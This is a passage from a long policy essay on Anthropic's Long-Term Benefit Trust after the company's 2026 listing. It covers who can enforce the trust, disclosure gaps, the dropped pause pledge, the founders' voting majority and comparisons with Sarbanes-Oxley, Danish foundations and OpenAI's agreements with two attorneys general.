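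The company and its stockholders may not be the only ones who can hold the trustees to the agreement. Morley and colleagues list who may enforce it but don't describe the list as complete. Under general trust law, a trustee can usually go to court to stop a serious breach by a fellow trustee. The Delaware institution that serves as administrative trustee might also be able to, though its narrow powers may not extend that far. A state attorney general can enforce a charitable trust but probably can't enforce this one, because the statute Anthropic relied on deals with noncharitable trusts.

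In practice the claim is nearly right, because all the likely plaintiffs own part of Anthropic, run it or belong to the Trust. The company's own right to sue may also be less useful than it looks, because a company's board normally decides whether to bring an important lawsuit, and Class T directors hold a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board.

The trustees might need to sue Anthropic, too. As a stockholder, the Trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to settle a disputed election or removal of a director, and the court handles such cases quickly. Disputes about information would be harder. Under a separate agreement described by Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs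 the benefit. If Anthropic withheld test results for an unreleased model, the trustees would have to show that no exception applied, possibly without having seen the results.

### Suing the directors

A lawsuit over the public benefit purpose targets directors who fail to balance the three interests. Trustees are not directors, so they cannot be sued on this ground.

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of a company's outstanding shares to sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The listing therefore greatly reduced the value of the shares needed to sue. Plaintiffs can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, as CNA notes.

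The 2% test counts outstanding shares, so the starting valuation should exclude stock options and restricted stock, which the $1.5 trillion figure includes. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) gives about $1.1 trillion without them. The Paypers gives about $1.3 trillion at the first day's close.

| | At the offer price of $83 | At the first close of $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
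| Value of 2% of the outstanding shares | About $22 billion | About $26 billion |
| Shares needed to reach $2 million | 24,097 | 20,583 |

At the offer price, meeting the 2% test would cost 11,000 times as much as meeting the dollar test. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could qualify together under the dollar test, as could a campaign group with a rich donor. Such a suit would be the closest thing to public enforcement in the arrangement, although the plaintiffs would be suing as stockholders.

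Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. The law protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of them. Owning stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the three interests, so plaintiffs could not prove bias from the directors' stock awards alone.

Plaintiffs would also struggle to show how much public benefit the directors should have delivered. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an article that Boston 25 News carried, cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. OpenAI has a stricter rule, at least on paper. CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' interests, on safety and security issues. A court could apply that rule more easily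 because the directors could not defend a dangerous release by pointing to profits.

The public has no claim under section 365 of the same law, which provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model might still sue the company under ordinary law, such as negligence law, but could not ask a court to decide that the directors had struck the wrong balance or that the trustees should have replaced them.

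### Which documents are public

| Document | What it would show | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The rights of the Class T share and the other classes | On file with Delaware since 2021; copies have circulated online since 2024 |
| Bylaws | Rules for meetings and committees | Federal rules require them with the registration statement, so they should have been public by 18 November 2026 |
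| Prospectus | Anthropic's own description of the Trust | Public in preliminary form since 26 October 2026 and in final form since the November offering |
| Trust agreement | Trustees' duties, removal, enforcement and amendment | Private on 7 October 2026; later publication unconfirmed |
| Voting agreement | Any promises about how the Trust fills board seats | Private on 7 October 2026; later publication unconfirmed |
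| Investors' rights agreement | Any special powers of early investors | Private on 7 October 2026; later publication unconfirmed |

The trust agreement is the most important of these, and it is unclear whether Anthropic filed it as an exhibit to its registration statement. In early October, loops thought this might happen and considered a delay of a month or two tolerable. On 22 October, Bilanz described the Trust's provisions as undisclosed, but Anthropic's registration statement was still confidential then.

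Anthropic will probably file the Trust agreement, because federal rules require companies to file important contracts that fall outside their ordinary business, and a contract that governs who chooses most of the board seems to qualify. Anthropic could argue that the agreement belongs to the Trust, a separate body, and that a summary in the prospectus is enough. Readers can see whether the agreement was filed by checking the exhibit list in the registration statement, which is free on EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's online database.

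The listing has made some of the structure's history public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a lawyer who works on such deals, reports that EDGAR now has seven versions of the registration statement, including the first confidential draft. The first draft contained no founder share, but a later one added it. Outsiders can therefore compare what Anthropic wrote about the Trust before and after the founders acquired their 50.1% of the general vote.

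The regulator's comments on the drafts were not yet public when the column appeared. The regulator normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect to release such letters, which here means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. If its staff asked who could override or sue the trustees, the letters should include Anthropic's answers.

The prospectus also seems to cover the power to override the Trust, whose terms were previously in private documents. thezvi concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. That passage is a starting point for working out how a failsafe amendment works after the listing.

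### What the secrecy suggests

In 2024, critics inferred that Anthropic keeps the trust agreement private because its terms are weak. The inference has some force. Anthropic asks for credit for the agreement, so it should expect people to want to read it.

The silence has innocent explanations, though they don't all cover the same years. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic declined to answer a columnist's questions about its filing because of the "quiet period", during which federal rules restrict what a company can say around a stock offering. That explains why executives avoided interviews that autumn, but not the silence from 2023 until the company began preparing its offering. The quiet period also didn't prevent Anthropic from including the agreement in the registration statement.

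Anthropic may also have promised its investors confidentiality, or been reluctant to publish terms it expected to rewrite for the listing. Both reasons are plausible, but the second should no longer apply because the new structure is in place. If the agreement is still private a few months after the listing, the critics' inference will be stronger than it was in 2024, although it will still be an inference about a document few people have read.

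Other companies have published such an agreement. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, published amendments to its trust agreement with a full updated copy. Readers can see, for example, that the parties who fund the trust commit only that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts, and can judge how much that wording is worth. Meta had less at stake because its Oversight Board does not elect company directors, but that difference also gives the public a greater interest in Anthropic's agreement.

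### What the listing adds

Investors can sue if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits a fact needed to make it accurate. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing they investigated properly. Some of Anthropic's claims about the Trust are now more credible because of this liability. For example, a statement that trustees own no Anthropic shares would be false if a trustee secretly owned some, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to check.

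This helps much less with statements about aims. According to NDTV Profit, the registration statement describes the Trust as intended to operate independently. To challenge that statement, a plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic had no such intention. Anthropic also warned investors that it might not achieve its stated purpose (Los Angeles Times) and that pursuing the public benefit could mean delaying or abandoning business opportunities (NDTV Profit). These warnings make it harder for investors to claim they were misled.

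Securities law also compensates investors for financial losses, and a misleading statement about the trustees' independence might not cause any. If it emerged that the trustees always deferred to management, some investors might welcome the news and the share price could rise. Stockholders would then have no loss to sue over, even though the public had lost the protection that independent trustees were meant to provide.

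Once listed, a company must also generally announce within four business days the arrival or departure of a director, any change to its charter or bylaws, and any important change to the rights of its registered stock. Directors must report their trades in the company's stock, usually within two business days. The prospectus already gives each founder's shareholding, as Financial Express reports.

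Most of these rules don't apply to trustees, because they are neither directors nor executives of Anthropic. The company must disclose large payments to anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and the Trust holds all of Class T. That is probably why investors learned that Anthropic had paid the Trust $8.4 million. But the rule may not cover a grant to a charity or think tank that a trustee runs, because the trustee may not count as a holder of the Trust's shares. Lawyers commonly say that when three or more people decide by majority how to vote a block of shares, none of them individually counts as its holder. The rules are even less likely to cover trustees' other investments, their spouses' shares or any job talks with Anthropic.

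The trustees' deliberations are also private. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect certain company records, such as the minutes of board meetings, but the Trust's minutes are not company records. Outsiders have no right to know how the trustees voted, what information they asked for or whether Anthropic refused to provide it. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, Anthropic must describe the disagreement publicly and file any letter the director wrote about it. No comparable rule would require Anthropic to explain why a trustee resigned for the same reason.

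## What happens when overseers and a company disagree

There is no public sign that the Trust has ever opposed Anthropic's management on anything important. The trustees may have settled disagreements in private, or had none. At OpenAI, the directors openly dismissed their chief executive in November 2023. They had the legal power to do so, but he was reinstated within five days.

### What the trustees have visibly done

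By late October 2026 the trustees had elected four directors and four new trustees. When Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January, Anthropic published a statement in which Shah praised their part in appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. Kahn reports that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. That advice is private.

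There is no public report of the Trust removing a director, refusing something management wanted or criticising a decision. Kreps is the only Trust-appointed director known to have left the board, and he resigned.

In 2026, however, Anthropic gave up a safety pledge and gave its founders a majority of the general vote, two decisions that the trustees could hardly have ignored.

### The dropped pledge to pause

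Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules about which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards fell behind, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of complaints, which thezvi presents alongside the company's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

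The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees presumably saw the new version before it took effect. They had no veto, and their advice is not public. Only three trustees were in office, and only Shah had served for at least a year. Cuéllar, one of the other two, went to work for Anthropic six months later. His move makes the lack of published advice more awkward, though it doesn't show that he was lenient with the company in February.

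The directors elected by the Trust were not a majority of the board either. Liddell joined on 13 February, eleven days before the policy took effect. If the board voted after he arrived, the Trust had elected three of six directors, and if it voted earlier, two of five. The other three directors could have approved the rewrite in both cases, assuming the chief executive could already break ties. The trustees could probably have elected a majority by then if they had filled their board seats sooner.

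A serious argument for the rewrite is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may leave everyone worse off. Trustees who have to balance stockholders' interests against the public's could accept this in good faith. But the same argument would also justify dropping almost any burdensome commitment once competitors catch up, so it matters whether the trustees examined it or just went along. A page of reasons from them would have helped outsiders judge that.

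Version 3.0 of the policy keeps the trustees informed. Once the chief executive and another company officer have approved a risk report, Anthropic shares it, and the internal feedback on it, with both the board and the Trust, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, says the trustees can also ask for an outside review of a report. Neither source is strong, and the policy itself is the place to check. If the trustees can ask for a review, that may be their most useful right in a dispute over safety, because it would give them technical advice from people who don't work for Anthropic.

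### The founders' majority

The trustees had more leverage over the founders' new voting share, which Anthropic added to its plans after its first draft filing in June. The board normally had to approve the charter change that created the share, and from 22 May until at least 7 October the Trust had elected three of the six directors in office.

Dario Amodei could break a tie only if he had no conflict of interest, and he had an obvious one because the proposal would give him and six colleagues 50.1% of the general vote. So if the Trust's three directors had all voted against it, the proposal should have failed 3–3. At least one of them probably supported it or abstained, assuming the board voted while Kreps's seat was empty. The trustees could also have replaced any of the three beforehand. They may not have liked the new structure, but they don't seem to have used their power to stop it.

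The trustees may have had good reasons. Without the founders' share, ordinary investors would have gained control of the general vote on the day of the listing, and many of them would care mainly about profit. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, in its filing, called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the trustees may have agreed.

That argument doesn't cover the nominating committee's power over the seventh director, which protects the founders from the Trust. The founders' 50.1% already protects the company from investors. In *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried concludes that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how the company is governed. His second point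 is fair for the structure as a whole, but the trustees did lose sole control of the seat that completed their majority.

### Reading a quiet record

The Trust could be effective without ever disagreeing with the company in public. Managers who expect the trustees to object may drop a plan before proposing it, or change it after a private conversation. Staff might also become less candid with trustees who embarrassed the company in the press. But the public record would also show no disputes if the trustees never asked a difficult question.

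The silence is therefore weak evidence that the Trust is passive. Suppose a reader initially thinks the Trust is equally likely to be effective or passive. Suppose also that an effective Trust would have had a 30% chance of a public dispute in its first three years, and a passive one a 5% chance. After three years without a public dispute, the probability that the Trust is effective falls from 50% to 42% (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95)). These percentages are invented, but the result doesn't change much unless one expects effective trustees to have public disputes often.

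Anthropic's sacrifices are evidence that its founders will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but they don't settle what happens when the founders won't, which is the situation the Trust exists for. In his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei listed several sacrifices, including the delay of the company's Mythos model, strict filtering of biological content, a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. In these accounts, neither man credits the trustees with any of the decisions.

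Better evidence would come from cases where the trustees and management wanted different things:

- a plan that management changed after the trustees objected, with the earlier draft to prove it
- an outside review that the trustees requested over management's doubts
- a refusal by Anthropic to give the trustees information, and what they did about it
- a director whom the trustees replaced because of a decision about safety

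The Trust could publish its disagreements after a delay, to protect commercial secrets. Bernanke is familiar with such a system from the Federal Reserve, which releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Attendance figures would be less useful, because people can meet every week and still defer to the chief executive.

### How OpenAI's directors lost

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI's investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Altman had helped design this structure to keep the company's decisions free of market incentives. The board had six members, including Altman, and its outside directors held no equity.

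1. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. Three of the four were outsiders, and the other was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.
2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night chose a new interim chief executive, the second in three days.
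3. By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and promised to take any colleagues who followed. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
4. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. TIME reports that two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Sutskever also lost his seat.

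OpenAI's directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out on the last day of the dispute, and no one had outvoted them or taken them to court. But more than 90% of the staff were threatening to leave, which would have left the directors in charge of very little. The employees also had money at risk, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

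The case is a poor test of whether overseers can stop a dangerous product. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also made avoidable mistakes. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and never offered the staff a reason that might have persuaded them. The case does show that legal authority over a company's leader can have little effect if the staff and the main investor side with the leader. It doesn't prove that overseers without equity always lose, because better preparation might have saved these directors.

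### Which of these pressures exist at Anthropic

The figures for Anthropic's staff and cash come from its registration statement, as thezvi reports them.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers' power over the chief executive | Directors could dismiss him themselves | Trustees can replace three of seven directors, who need a fourth vote |
| Leaders' votes | Altman and Brockman had two of six board votes | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors |
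| Staff | About 770 | About 5,300 in September 2026 |
| Staff's shares | Private, with a sale planned | Listed, with a daily market price |
| Backers that also supply computing power | Microsoft | Amazon and Google, among others |
| Money | Reliant on Microsoft's support | $131 billion in hand in June 2026, before the listing |

Anthropic's investors would find it harder to cut off the company's money, because it could continue for a long time on the cash it has and has more than one supplier of computing power. But it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. If the board held back an important model for a year, the company would still have to pay its cloud bills, which would give management a strong argument for releasing the model.

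Anthropic's staff could be as powerful as OpenAI's were. Amodei has worried that the sums involved could make it harder to keep employees who care about the mission, according to Fortune (2026). One job candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted in an interview that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. That feeling is ordinary, and thousands of employees who have it could put heavy pressure on a director who caused the share price to collapse.

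However, Anthropic's employees might not all take management's side. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some current employees have also called for slower training of new models. If the trustees acted over a specific danger and explained it well, which OpenAI's directors did not do, part of the staff might support them.

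The biggest difference is the founders' legal position. Altman lost his board seat and his job at the same time, and had to negotiate his return. If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he could remain a director, because the trustees have no power over his seat. He would also keep his vote in the Founder LLC. If thezvi has read the filing correctly, the founders might be able to formally overrule the Trust with the employees' help, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get the same result.

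Anthropic's general counsel was therefore right that the Trust could not suddenly dismiss a chief executive as OpenAI's board did. That limit should worry anyone who hopes the trustees could act quickly in an emergency. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see something similar happening at Anthropic. The pressure would fall on the directors the trustees elected, and perhaps on the trustees themselves.

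### What scholars made of the filing

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who doubts that the trustees could remove a majority of the board, is more hopeful about Anthropic's legal form. In La Nación, he cites Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations, and the trustees contribute by choosing directors who would do so.

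Gadinis also expects the listing to help, since investors will ask questions and Anthropic will want to earn their trust by answering. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but few asked about the governance structure, according to The Irish Times. Investors will probably ask about the Trust once it threatens to cost them money, and they may then want the Trust to do less.

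Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporters as Gadinis that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She expects competition, including from Chinese open-source models, to tempt American companies to reconsider their guardrails. The February rewrite fits that worry because it made a safety commitment depend on how close Anthropic's rivals were. Kreps also warns that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they build is good for humanity and so fail to ask the right questions. Her warning is a good argument for having trustees from outside Silicon Valley, like Bernanke and Stubbs.

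Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School has focused on what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit, which he discussed with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about the filing. In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, Tallarita argued that corporate leaders have little incentive to help other groups at stockholders' expense, even when they promise to. On that view, Anthropic was right to change who elects the directors instead of relying on their good intentions, but paying those directors in stock works against the change.

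Fried (2026) and a co-author worry about the opposite danger, that a mission's guardians will damage the company. They draw on Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board has repeatedly fought its corporate owner, and argue that this risk can explain why Anthropic let a large majority of investors remove the Trust. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Ben & Jerry's is still a useful counterexample to OpenAI, because its board kept fighting for years.

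Anthropic's trustees may soon be tested over the pace of AI development. On the day of the Nasdaq listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to ...". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. But thezvi concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. If its rivals refuse, the trustees will have to decide whether to hold Amodei to his promise or accept the condition in the filing.

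## What a statute would add to private independence rules

Anthropic wrote the rules meant to keep the trustees independent, and the people with a clear right to enforce them own part of the company or run it. A statute could give someone else the right to enforce such rules. Judging by three existing arrangements, it would add most to enforcement, amendment and disclosure. It would add less to the definition of independence, because Anthropic's ban on owning shares already goes further than any of the three.

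### Audit committees at listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 covers the audit committee, the directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. They hire the outside auditor. They must also approve in advance any other work the auditor does for the company, under the provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*.

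Committee members may not take consulting, advisory or other fees from the company, even indirectly, apart from their pay for serving on the board, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. They also may not be affiliates, which roughly means people who control the company or are controlled by it. The detailed rule counts fees paid to a member's spouse or minor children, and to a law or consulting firm in which the member is a partner.

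Congress left much of the enforcement to the stock exchanges. Section 301 required the SEC, the stock market regulator, to instruct them. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains that in April 2003 the SEC told them to refuse to list any company that did not comply. A company that falls short gets a chance to fix the problem first, which is sensible because delisting would hurt the stockholders the rule protects.

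Each board decides whether its own members pass the tests, according to a second alert on Mondaq. But the board has to apply tests that it did not write and cannot change.

Section 301 does not apply to trustees, because they are not directors. If it did, it would cover fees paid to a trustee's spouse, which Anthropic's announcements do not mention. It would still let trustees own Anthropic shares, as audit committee members commonly do at other companies. It would probably also allow a grant to a charity that a trustee runs, since the rule on payments to a member's organisation is about professional services.

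Who writes an independence rule affects who can grant exemptions from it, as Anthropic's committees show. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies let Anthropic put its president on the nominating committee. Anthropic could not have put her on the audit committee, because Congress requires that committee's members to be independent and Nasdaq cannot waive the requirement. Congress could also have written an exemption, so a statutory rule is not necessarily stricter than a private one.

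### Danish foundations that own companies

Enterprise foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Like the Trust, these foundations are privately created and have a stated purpose and no owner. Their boards usually have more reason than Anthropic's trustees to care about profit, because dividends pay for the foundations' grants. But the foundations also have a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, which reviews each foundation's registration, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024).

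The act that governs these foundations is Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*. It leaves each foundation's charter to settle how board members get their seats, within some limits:

- The founder and close relatives cannot form a majority of the board without the authority's consent.
- The managers of a company that the foundation controls cannot appoint members of the foundation's board.
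- Board members can receive only customary pay, and the authority can reduce it. The ban on other benefits also covers their spouses, partners and minor children.
- Board members may not speculate in the shares of companies that the foundation controls.

The authority can demand information, appoint investigators at the foundation's expense and order the board to comply with the law. It can remove members who prove unfit, and it fills a seat if nobody makes the appointment the charter requires. The foundation's auditor must promptly report any significant breach to the authority.

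Two of these powers would have mattered at the Trust. The Trust had at least one vacancy for 34 months, and a supervisor could have filled the empty seats if the trust agreement required five trustees. Danish foundations also need the authority's permission to change their charters, even when the charter lets someone else amend it. A change of purpose needs a second agency's consent as well. Under such a rule, Anthropic's stockholders would have to persuade an official that a failsafe amendment was justified before they could carry it out.

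The act contains no full definition of independence. A committee publishes recommendations on good governance, and each foundation must state whether it follows them and explain any departure. *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, by the Danish law firm HjulmandKaptain, notes that a departure brings no immediate sanction, though the authority may ask questions about it. A form completed by Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet shows that one recommendation is to disclose whether each board member counts as independent. So the public gets the foundation's own answer, and the authority can investigate if it doubts that answer.

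### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

Two state attorneys general used charity law to secure OpenAI's terms, which are not a statute. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case were "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year and ended with the nonprofit still in control. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate memorandum with OpenAI the same week.

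The resulting rules are stronger than the Trust's in several places:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Anthropic's trustees share one of their four seats with the founders' side. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) reports that employees vote if the company and the Trust disagree about that seat, so the nominating committee may not be able to block candidates forever.
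- Only independent directors may sit on the company's nominating committee.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- If the two sides disagree about which staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Anthropic can refuse some requests from its trustees.
- The nonprofit must approve changes that single out its special shares for harm, including changes made through a merger. This closes the gap that a merger might open at Anthropic.

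The agreement also gives California a continuing role. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review such a deal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior people at the company must be available to meet officials every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

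The attorneys general got less on independence itself. The company's board decides which of its own directors are independent. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the others can sit on both boards and oversee themselves. Anthropic separates the two roles more fully, because none of its trustees is a director. California's memorandum also has no rule about who chooses the nonprofit's directors, whose position is closest to that of Anthropic's trustees.

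A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Outsiders have much the same doubt about the Trust. A legal agreement does not remove that doubt, but it does give an official the right to ask what the nonprofit has been doing.

Neither attorney general could easily demand the same terms from Anthropic. They had leverage over OpenAI because it held charitable assets and needed them not to object. Anthropic has been a company with stockholders from the start, so a public enforcer would probably need new legislation.

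### The four arrangements compared

| | The Trust | Section 301 | Danish enterprise foundations | OpenAI's 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines independence | Anthropic, mainly in the trust agreement | Congress and the regulator; each board applies the tests | Parliament sets minimum rules; a committee recommends fuller ones | The company's board, under a general standard |
| Who appoints | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | The board appoints committee members from among the directors | Whoever the charter names, within legal limits; the authority fills gaps | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors |
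| Who can change the rule | Trustees and stockholders together; possibly a supermajority of stockholders alone | Congress, and the regulator on details | Parliament for the act; the authority must approve changes to a charter | OpenAI and California must both agree to end the memorandum |
| Who enforces it | Anthropic and some long-term stockholders | The regulator and the exchanges | The Danish Business Authority | The attorneys general; California can go to court under the memorandum |
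| Who can see compliance | Investors see a summary in the prospectus; the trust agreement was private in early October 2026 | Investors, through company disclosures | The authority; the public sees the register and the foundation's statement on governance | The attorneys general see most; the public gets a yearly report on the mission |

None of these arrangements gives an ordinary member of the public a special right to sue, but in the last three, a public body can act without owning shares. That body decides whether to act, so the protection depends on its budget and politics.

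### What AI laws require

AI laws have mostly regulated models and safety procedures rather than company boards. The EU AI Act sets independence rules for the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems and the scientific experts who advise regulators, but not for a developer's directors or the people who choose them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in this respect. It covers safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents, so a developer could comply with it while its founders chose every director. WXXI News reported in October 2026, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

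Two California bills come somewhat closer to the subject. In the versions legislators debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. Both concern people who check a developer's work from outside, so Anthropic's trustees would not need to change anything even if California enacted the bills in that form.

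It is unconfirmed whether Illinois's SB 315 has an independence requirement. If the final text includes one, readers should check whether it covers only auditors or also directors and the people who elect them.

Legislators outside Delaware have a legal reason not to regulate who may choose Anthropic's board. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes about its directors, so a New York or Illinois rule would invite a lawsuit. Delaware could change its own corporation law, and Congress could legislate for the whole country.

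Anthropic signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it is no substitute for a statute. A signatory that put its founders' friends on the committee might face criticism, but no legal penalty.

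### The case for private rules

Anthropic gave the Trust its power about two years after the company was founded. A legislature would have needed longer than that to agree on a definition of an AI company. Delaware's attorney general already had the legal powers she needed to review a single restructuring, and the review still took her more than a year.

A company can also promise more than legislators would demand. Congress lets audit committee members own stock, and it would be very unlikely to require every AI developer to let outsiders who own no stock choose most of its board. If Anthropic had waited for a law to require this, it would probably have had an ordinary board in 2026.

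Private rules are also easier to correct than a statute. Morley and colleagues called the Trust a "modest experiment", and nobody could have known in 2023 whether it would work. A law passed then might have locked every company it covered into a bad design. Under private rules, companies can try different arrangements, and legislators can later copy the better ones.

This is a good reason to have started with private rules, but a less convincing reason to keep them private forever. The company strongly influences how the rules change, and it can loosen an inconvenient rule as quickly as it can fix a weak one. The main known change to the trustees' powers since 2023 gave a committee that includes an executive a say over the trustees' fourth director.

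### The case for a statute

A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic could one day argue against the Trust on the same grounds it gave for dropping its pledge to pause, since trustees who can slow a company down are a disadvantage if no other company has them. That argument would be much weaker if every leading developer had similar overseers.

A company's stockholders also cannot vote to amend a statute. If the law required the trustees to have sole control of certain seats, the founders and the trustees could not bargain that control away.

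The largest benefit of a statute would be a public enforcer. Unlike the company and its big investors, an attorney general has no shares to protect and could act for the people who might be harmed.

But legislation also has serious risks. AI developers are rich enough to influence the drafting, and a weak definition of independence could do more harm than having no definition. A company that now bars its trustees from owning shares might relax the ban and still truthfully claim to meet the legal standard.

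Politicians could also use the law to remove overseers they dislike. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a separate board to supervise auditors and protected its members from dismissal without good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and in 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chair. An American agency with the Danish authority's powers could remove an AI company's trustees during a political dispute. The danger is plausible because Anthropic has already clashed with the US Department of War.

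Statutory definitions can be hard to change. A law that barred trustees from having any financial interest in an AI developer would exclude almost everyone with a pension, and the legislature might take years to correct it. Denmark has had a related problem with its separate law on non-commercial foundations. According to Plesner's *Proposal to modernise the Danish Foundations Act and enhance supervision*, a committee there has recommended relaxing the strict rules on changing a foundation's articles. Congress reduced this risk in section 301 by letting the regulator exempt particular relationships, though companies can then lobby the regulator for exemptions.

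A later legislature could repeal the law as well. Section 301 has survived for more than 20 years, but in 2010 Congress exempted smaller companies from a different part of the same Act. Companies can also reincorporate in another state if they dislike their current state's law, as Tesla did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Anthropic would need its board's approval to move, and the founders' votes would probably carry the stockholder vote. Companies couldn't avoid a federal law by changing states, but a federal law would be much harder to pass.

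These risks are greatest when officials choose or dismiss the overseers, and smaller when officials can only ask a court to enforce published rules. The most sensible law would therefore leave the choice of new trustees to the existing trustees and focus on enforcement, amendment and disclosure.

### Six example clauses

The clauses below could form part of Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. They would apply to any AI developer that tells investors or the public that independent trustees choose some of its directors. Developers without trustees would have no new duties, so competing companies would still face different rules, and some developers might abolish their trustees to escape the law. Requiring every developer to have trustees would solve that problem but would be a far more ambitious law.

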